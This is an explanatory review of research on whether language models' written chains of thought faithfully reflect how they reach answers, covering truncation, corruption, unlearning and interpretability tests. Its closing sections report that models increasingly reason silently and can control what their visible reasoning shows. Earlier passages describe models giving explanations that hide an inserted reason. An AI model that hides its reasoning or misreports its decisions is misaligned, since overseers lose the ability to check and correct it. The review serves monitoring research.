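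Fifty continuations are enough to detect a jump that large. If the model reaches the answer in 26 of 50 runs before a step and 47 of 50 after it, the increase is 42 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. An increase from 50 to 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that detecting it reliably would take about 392 continuations from each point.

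They get around this by assuming that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps. If it is level for 25 steps, they can combine 1,250 continuations on that side of the jump. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent certain that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, and if they can attribute the change to that step alone. To check the method, they selected steps using half of the continuations and tested them again on the other half. Between 97 and 99 per cent of the selected steps passed again. When they tested each step separately, without combining neighbours, only 10 to 36 per cent did.

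Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its extended reasoning switched off, and about 0.5 per cent with it switched on. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, similarly found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. A rater who gives every sentence roughly equal weight will therefore misjudge most of them.

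### Chains in which no single step mattered

Du and colleagues also used their measure in a hint test. Qwen3-1.7B read 100 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The posts were chosen because an online community had clearly judged each author to be in the wrong. A second version of each prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The model took the author's side in 37 cases without the expert's opinion and in 95 with it.

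At least one consequential step appeared in 58 per cent of the chains without the expert, but in only 15 per cent of those with the expert. In one example, the model goes back and forth for several paragraphs about a cruel joke, then cites the expert and decides that the author did nothing wrong. The probability of that answer had been close to 100 per cent from the start, although a reader would probably pick the sentence about the expert as the turning point. This chain might well pass a hint test because it acknowledges the hint, but its apparent deliberation had no measurable effect on the outcome.

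The result shows that the particular sentences a reader sees were replaceable, but the model may still have needed to write a chain. Each of the 50 continuations contains its own reasoning, and all of them could reach the same answer through similar arguments. The result is therefore compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that part of a hint's effect passes through the chain.

### Two meanings of "important"

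A step can be necessary and still have an importance of zero by Du and colleagues' definition. Suppose the loan model has just written that the debt is 40 per cent of income. In 90 per cent of continuations, its next sentence is that this leaves too little room for repayments, and it then refuses the loan 95 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent it writes something else and refuses only 45 per cent of the time. The probability of refusal before the sentence is

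0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

so writing the sentence raises it by only 5 percentage points. Compared with writing something else, though, the sentence raises it by 50 points. Du and colleagues prove that the two figures are always related in this way:

effect compared with other sentences = step importance / (1 − probability that the model writes the sentence)

Here that is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.50. If the model were almost certain to write the sentence, the sentence's importance would be close to zero, even if the refusal depended heavily on it. Du and colleagues accept this because such a sentence adds nothing to what we could already predict about the model. An applicant who asks why she was refused probably wants the other figure, which measures how much the refusal depended on the sentence.

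That figure is harder to measure because it requires deciding when two sentences count as different. *Thought Anchors* (2025) scores how similar sentences are in meaning and compares the original sentence with continuations that begin differently. In the loan example, only about 5 of 50 continuations would begin differently, so the estimate would be very noisy.

When researchers remove a sentence from a chain of reasoning, its content may come back later. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience and measures how many times researchers must intervene to stop it. It then compares the original chain with ones in which the content never appears. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) handles repetition differently, testing each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers slightly altered. A step that only repeats earlier content might seem useless in the first test but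 matter in the second.

The deletion experiment and Du and colleagues' measure therefore miss different things:

| Situation | Deleting the sentence | Continuing 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| The chain contains the same fact twice | May miss both copies | Can detect the first copy if it changed the probability |
| The model would almost certainly have written the sentence anyway | Can detect its effect, unless the model restores the content | Gives an importance near zero |
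| The sentence changes the wording of the next one but not the answer | Counts it as crucial | Gives an importance near zero |
| The probability rises slowly over many steps | May find no single crucial sentence | May miss the rise or credit one step with all of it |

In simulations where the probability rose steadily over ten steps, Du and colleagues' procedure still labelled a single step as consequential 67 per cent of the time. They estimate that such gradual rises affect a small minority of chains, though the rises are more common when extended reasoning is switched on.

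### Language models as readers

Du and colleagues asked four language models, rather than human readers, to judge how much each step had changed the probability of the final answer. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.6-27B. They received the question, its correct answer, the full response and the step, so they had at least as much information as a typical human rater. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models on steps whose importance they had measured.

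The researchers scored each judge by ranking all the steps by the size of the effect the judge predicted, then checking how many near the top were consequential. The score summarises this over the whole ranking, and a random order would get about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the measurements contain chance errors. To estimate the best achievable score, they used half the continuations to predict the labels calculated from the other half.

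| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.02 |
| Best untrained judge, all responses | 0.065 |
| Trained judges, responses with a right answer | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Trained judges, responses with a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Best achievable | about 0.6 |

These scores are for problems from the same collections as the training data, and the pattern was similar on a separate maths contest. The best untrained judge scored about three times as high as a random ordering but only a ninth of the best achievable score. Larger untrained judges did better, but the smallest trained judge was about as good as the largest.

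The difference between responses with right and wrong answers was even clearer among the steps that the trained judges ranked highest. Among the top 0.5 per cent of steps in responses with a wrong answer, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of 61 per cent. For responses with a right answer, the figure was only 8 to 16 per cent, although the achievable maximum was 72 per cent.

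Mistakes may be easier to spot than good ideas. Du and colleagues also suggest that when a model gets a problem wrong, the step that mattered is often the one that states the final answer, and a judge can learn to look for that. Either way, the text is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a model reached a sound conclusion than to someone looking for the source of an error.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, got a similar result with a stronger judge and a definition based on deletion. They studied correct answers to hard maths problems by five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3-7B. They looked for a small set of steps that was enough for the model to reach the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and counted those steps as important. Removing many steps together avoids some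 of the trouble with repetition.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to classify individual steps as removable or not. Half of them were removable, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and Gemini was right at most 60 per cent. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity was right about 80 per cent of the time or more. The researchers had used the models' internals to help decide which steps were important. This could favour the classifier, so they also ran a control with other labels.

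Gemini's ranking of the steps was no more useful. On the larger set of problems, removing steps in Gemini's order left 32 to 41 per cent of the relevant part of the chain, while removing them in random order left 24 to 32 per cent. The ranking may have reflected which steps a good written solution needs, some of which the models could apparently skip and still get the answer right.

### Readers who look for mistakes

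People do much better when the important step contains a visible error. *GPO* (2025), which presents a training method based on finding critical steps, includes a small survey with five reasoning chains that led to wrong answers. For each chain, participants saw four steps and chose the one most critical to the failure. Its method, which also has the model continue repeatedly from different points, had picked one of the four steps, and the other three were chosen at random.

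The shares of participants who chose the method's step were 44, 68, 88, 76 and 56 per cent. The average was 66 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. All the published percentages are even numbers, which would be consistent with a group of 50 people.

The question with the highest agreement asks how many objects someone has, given a microwave, a lamp, four cars, a stove, a toaster and a bed. The model counts the microwave and the lamp, notes that the cars add four, but then calls the stove the fifth object and reaches a total of 7 instead of 9. Readers can find the mistake by counting along, which is the same skill that Zhou and colleagues tested with planted errors. Five questions are too few to show how often people would succeed in general, but the result fits the finding that trained judges did better on wrong answers.

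There is little evidence about expert readers. In *ARBOR* (2026), four language-model researchers checked steps that a program had flagged as reasoning failures, such as needless repetition. They confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision, or 63 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers used a broader definition of repetition than the program's. They judged only whether each step was a failure of the stated kind, so the exercise doesn't show whether experts can find the steps that a successful answer depended on.

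The tests also provide little evidence about the most capable models. Du and colleagues measured step importance only in open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the other experiments also used open models. Both deletion and repeated continuation require the raw chain and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. Outsiders can't do this with commercial apps that show only a summary of the reasoning.

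## Tests that alter the reasoning text or examine the model's internals

A tester can also leave the question alone and change the reasoning chain. If the model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, that half probably made little difference. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for such tests with four kinds of change:

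1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and had the model answer at once.
2. They had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and compared the final answers.
3. They replaced the whole chain with filler, which was just rows of dots.
4. They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain and let the original model continue.

Most of the experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged only four sentences. Lanham and colleagues summarised the truncation test by plotting how often a shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one and measuring the area above the curve. Suppose the loan model gives its final answer 40 per cent of the time with no chain, 50 per cent with a quarter of it, 70 per cent with half, 90 per cent with three quarters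 and 100 per cent with all of it. Joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.30 above the curve. A model that gave the same answer however little of the chain it had would score 0.

| Questions | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score | Right without a chain | Right with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
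| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on each of three sets of school science questions. On the logic questions it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only 1 point, so it must have turned right answers wrong nearly as often as it turned wrong answers right.

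Filler did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the model benefited from the content of its reasoning and not just from the extra computation. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the exact phrasing probably didn't matter much.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to reason less faithfully, and suspect this is because these models can more often reach the answer without written reasoning. If so, the larger model's written reasoning may be unnecessary but not false.

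### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a tester edits the loan model's chain so that a debt of 12 is only 4 per cent of an income of 30, and the model still refuses the loan. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have recalculated the share from the file as 40 per cent and used that figure. A model that corrects the mistake arguably attends more closely to its reasoning than one that accepts it, yet it gets a lower score. The edited sentence may also have been unimportant to begin with, like most of the steps that Du and colleagues measured.

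A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it isn't conclusive. In one problem used by Lanham and colleagues, 30 per cent of an invented people own at least one television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the people own at least four. After a mistake inserted into its reasoning changed the 24 to 20, it got 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The researchers describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2 is slightly nearer to 6. The model clearly used the false figure, but the stated reasoning doesn't fully explain its choice.

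A tester who inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning also gives the model new text to react to. The model may follow a false statement it would never have written and ignore what it would otherwise have relied on. The result then shows how the model responds to someone else's reasoning, which may differ from how it uses its own.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that the format of the chain can also determine the result of these tests, at least for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 18." If a tester corrupts an early step but leaves this line in place, the model can copy the answer from it, which makes the early step seem unimportant. In chains without such a line, the same procedure showed that the early part mattered a great deal. The paper recommends asking the question with no chain, checking how the chains end, and corrupting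 every position in turn.

Researchers can also disagree about how to interpret a changed answer. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with a single "...". If the model then changed its answer, they counted the chain as faithful, because the text had affected the answer. A chain can therefore pass this test without mentioning a professor's influence. The loan model's chain could also pass, even if the applicant learned nothing from it about the name.

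### Corruption tests since 2025

In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Saffarini tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini inserted four types of error into each model's own reasoning on 30 problems, for a total of 1,320 trials. In each trial, the model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another that it worked out from scratch.

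Overall, 56.1 per cent of the trials counted as faithful. The newest models scored 67 to 69 per cent, older ones 50 to 59 per cent and the smallest 35 to 42 per cent. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models depended less on their chains, but this test also requires some skill at following a faulty argument to its conclusion, and newer models presumably have more of it. The score may therefore be a poor measure of whether they rely on their chains when nobody has told them to.

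The models also had to judge whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They recognised one in only 4.1 per cent of trials with a hint and 1.5 per cent without. If these rates were typical, unchanged answers would rarely mean that a model had noticed the mistake. But GPT-5 caught most of the errors when Chen and colleagues tested it against ReasonDiag, so the rates probably depend on how the tester words the question. Saffarini found, for example, that apparent detection rose above 95 per cent when the chains had templated, numbered steps, because the models only had to match pieces of text.

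Whether the answer changes is a crude measure, since a model's confidence can fall a long way before it switches to another answer. *LIFT* (2025) therefore uses probabilities to score truncation:

truncation score of step i = log p(answer | question, full chain) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

If the loan model refuses with a probability of 0.9 after the full chain and 0.45 when the chain stops just before the sentence about debt, the score is log(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. The score measures the combined effect of that sentence and everything after it. A score near 0 means that the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

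Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much confidence a model loses when one step is wrong. They start from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

margin = (logit of the right answer − highest logit of any other answer) / S

lost confidence = (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin| × 100

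S is the typical spread of the model's logits. If the margin is 8 with the clean chain and 2 with the corrupted one, the model has lost 75 per cent of its confidence. If the corrupted margin is 12, the result is −50 per cent, which means the mistake made the model more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues introduced S to compare different models, but it doesn't affect the percentage because it appears in both margins and cancels out.

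They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On arithmetic word problems, Llama lost 97 per cent of its confidence, DeepSeek-Coder 96 per cent and Gemma 61 per cent. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, DeepSeek-Coder lost 84 per cent, Llama lost 21 per cent, and Gemma's result was −52 per cent, although Gemma solved 99 per cent of the puzzles. (The paper's text swaps the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder figures for these puzzles, but both of its tables give them this way round.)

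Ye and colleagues think Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the chain only distracted it. Alternatively, the corruption itself may have pointed towards the right answer. In the paper's example, the corrupted step changes "every" to "no", and the puzzle's answer is "False".

Another problem is that the researchers cut the chain off after the corrupted step, so some of the lost confidence may come from the missing steps rather than the mistake. Comparing the result with a clean chain cut off at the same point would separate the two effects.

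The paper claims that the effect of a step peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, and that the text after that contributes little. But the nine peaks in its table range from 62 to 100 per cent, and only three fall within the stated range. In two cases the peak is the last step, so there is no later text for the claim to apply to.

### Inserted reasons and invented explanations

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason for a choice into a model's reasoning and later asked the model to explain that choice. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein. At the start of the model's reasoning, the researchers added a statement that it should leave this item out, giving a reason that was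 either extreme (the model hated humans, including Einstein) or plausible (propagandists had misused Einstein's name).

They ran each request 100 times per condition on three models, which gave 45,000 lists. After an insertion, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
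| Included it after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included it after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, so these models don't simply ignore what is in their chains of thought. But an explicit order to leave out Einstein is much more direct than an ordinary reasoning step, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' own sentences affect the lists as much.

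When the researchers asked for an explanation, the models usually gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted one, such as covering a range of fields. At least one answer referred to the private reasoning section and admitted what was in it, so that model evidently still had access to the text.

The rates of acknowledgement may be somewhat too low. According to the method section, the researchers asked the question only when a model had left the item out, but the results include 30,000 answers, one for every list with an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6 per cent of its lists with a plausible inserted reason, so there was no omission to acknowledge in those cases. If the total includes those lists, its rate among lists that omitted the item rises from 35.3 to 63 per cent (35.3/56.4). The same correction raises the rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1 to 6.9 per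 cent, so that part of the finding holds.

If a lender asks its model to explain a refusal after the decision, the model may therefore give a new justification, even when its chain of thought contains the reason.

### Removing the knowledge behind a step

If someone deletes a fact from a chain, the model may still know it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that changes to the text can therefore never show whether a chain matches what the model has stored in its weights. Their test changes the weights:

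1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, they train the model for five rounds to make the content words in that sentence less likely. This is known as unlearning.
3. They ask the altered model the same question and have it answer directly, with no chain.
4. If the answer changes after the unlearning of any sentence, they count the chain as faithful.

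Researchers might train the loan model to unlearn the information that a debt of 40 per cent leaves too little room for repayments. If the model then approved the loan, that information had presumably contributed to the original refusal.

Training can also damage a model's overall performance, so the researchers checked its answers to 20 other questions from the same collection. On average, 95 to 99 per cent stayed the same. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed either.

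The study covered four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Under the unlearning test, 22 to 71 per cent of the chains counted as faithful, depending on the model and question set. A version of Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test gave 16 to 65 per cent, and its figure was lower than the unlearning test's in 12 of the 16 combinations. Tutek and colleagues regard their percentages as a lower bound. An answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed or because the model could reach it by other valid reasoning, and neither would make the chain unfaithful.

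They also found that stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But heavier training might change more answers regardless of what it removed. The check on other questions can't rule this out, because it doesn't test whether the answer to the same question would change if the model unlearned an irrelevant fact.

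The test is also weak evidence of whether the model used its written reasoning. The researchers included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, and they measured the effect of unlearning on answers given without one. In effect, they assumed that the model's direct answer reflects its actual computation and checked whether the chain contains knowledge behind that answer. A chain can pass this test and fail the truncation test if the model knew the relevant facts and didn't need to write them down.

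In a sample of 100 cases, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a step supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned the step. Excluding steps whose unlearning made the answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27.

### Whether one kind of faithfulness improves another

If all these tests measured the same property, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models and two sets of questions in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had each model write several chains of thought per question, scored the chains with one test, and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones. In half of the runs, they also used the lowest-scoring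 chains as examples to avoid. They left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on how the tester decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

Training on one of the four text-based tests (truncation, inserted mistakes, filler and rewording) improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Gains carried over from one text-based test to another less often, in 96 of 144 cases. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes some sense, since a model scores well on rewording if its answer stays the same and on the other three tests if its answer changes.

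Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the better training target because its gains spread more consistently. The evidence for this is thin. Training on unlearning improved other scores in 47 of 55 cases, or 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the opposite direction. The 55 cases also omit one Llama configuration on one question set, which would have added five more. If none of those five had shown an improvement, the figure would drop to 78 per cent.

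The gains were mostly small, and many of the improvements shared by several tests came from chains that fitted their answers better. In one example, the original chain ended in the right option but contained reasons against it, while the chain after training contained a reason for it. A better fit is useful, but the loan model's chain already fits its decision perfectly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to check the scores against.

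### Comparing the text with internal activity

Some researchers study the numbers a model computes as it writes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined when an answer forms inside the model and when it appears in the text. After each reasoning step, they converted the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next word, as if it had to answer at that point. They counted the model as committed once the right answer had a probability above 30 per cent.

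Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the internal measure and the text agreed on an average of 61.9 per cent of steps, meaning that either both had reached the answer or neither had. Agreement ranged from 4 to 92 per cent depending on the model and problem set. In 58 per cent of the mismatches, the text continued after the internal answer had settled. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that models often settle on an answer well before the chain ends.

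The 61.9 per cent is not the share of steps that are faithful, because a model that forms a correct first guess, checks it and only then states it will produce mismatches throughout the check. The measure also tracks only the right answer, so it counts a model that has settled on a wrong answer as undecided. On a true-or-false question, a model that is guessing could pass the 30 per cent threshold, although Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent.

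Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS. It translates the activity in each layer of a model into the words which that activity makes the model more likely to write. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same questions, found the words that best separated them, and trained a simple classifier on how these words appeared and disappeared.

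Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that a method identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50 per cent. VERITAS reached 75 per cent on chains from Qwen3 and 74 per cent on chains from Llama 3.1, compared with 66 and 64 per cent for the best alternative methods. A language model that read only the text averaged about 58 per cent on Qwen3's chains, which also suggests that the text gives readers little evidence of whether a chain is faithful.

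VERITAS uses a model's internal activity, but its ground truth is the labels in two existing benchmarks. It learns to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes. If a label came from someone who had read only the chain of thought, the detector would partly be learning what people find plausible.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoid such labels by comparing two maps of the same chain. One shows which earlier steps logically support each later step. The other shows how much the earlier steps actually help to predict what the model writes next. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

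dependence on steps outside the stated support / total dependence on earlier steps

Suppose the text presents the loan refusal as following from the sentence about debt. If that sentence provides 3 units of information about the refusal and the other sentences add 1 more, the other sentences' share is 1/4. When this share was high for the final answer, models tended to be less certain of the answer. But the share was only weakly and inconsistently related to correctness, so a right answer is poor evidence of faithful reasoning.

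All of these quantities are measured without changing the question. The measure can detect reliance on an earlier sentence that the model didn't appear to use, but not on a name in the loan file, because the file is part of the question. The timing comparison has the same limitation, because the text and the internal answer can agree even if the name determined both.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

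The argument from necessity is a reason to trust some chains of reasoning more than others. A language model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps of computation for each word it writes. If a problem takes more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning it needs to compute one. When the model needs the reasoning, at least some of the text must contain information it used.

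Some evidence fits this view. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the chain of thought had the largest effect on the algebra problems, which the model could rarely solve without one. Dhoot and colleagues' results for hints that required a long calculation also fit.

Li and colleagues' results complicate this argument. The text and the internal answer tended to agree less in settings where writing a chain improved accuracy more, so a useful chain may be a poor record of when the model reached its answer. This doesn't refute the argument, since a model can depend on a calculation without writing down the result at the moment it reaches it.

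Even when a model has to write out a calculation to reach its answer, it doesn't have to write why it chose that calculation or which fact in the question prompted it. The text must also remain readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of trouble, calls the opportunity to do so fragile. More training by trial and error could move the text away from ordinary language. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make the text a less accurate account of its decisions. Rewarding the final answer could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer.

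*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores to track such changes on hard problems that a model solves. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the chain contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. The paper separates both from faithfulness. A chain could contain a complete, readable solution that differs from the one the model used, as the loan model's chain does.

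### Harder problems with less visible reasoning

In late 2026, models needed a chain of thought for a shrinking range of problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

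In one of the tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models that AISI had tested before could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

Judging a loan file with an income, a debt and a number of missed payments is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to write anything before it decides on a loan, so the applicant can't rely on the argument from necessity to conclude that the chain shows how the model decided. The newest models, at least, probably don't need a chain for many of the school-level questions in the tests above either. If they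 don't, truncating the chain or replacing it with filler will often leave the answer unchanged, whether or not the chain accurately describes how the model reaches it.

AISI also found that newer models are better at controlling what their written reasoning includes when testers explicitly tell them to, although they still find this hard to sustain over very long chains of reasoning. AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use, without such instructions.

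Models seem to get better at silent reasoning as they improve in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If so, developers can't easily avoid silent reasoning while they keep improving their base models.

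Written reasoning still contains useful information. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that monitors that can read a model's chain of thought detect misbehaviour better than those that see only its actions, and that longer chains are typically more informative. AISI also considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
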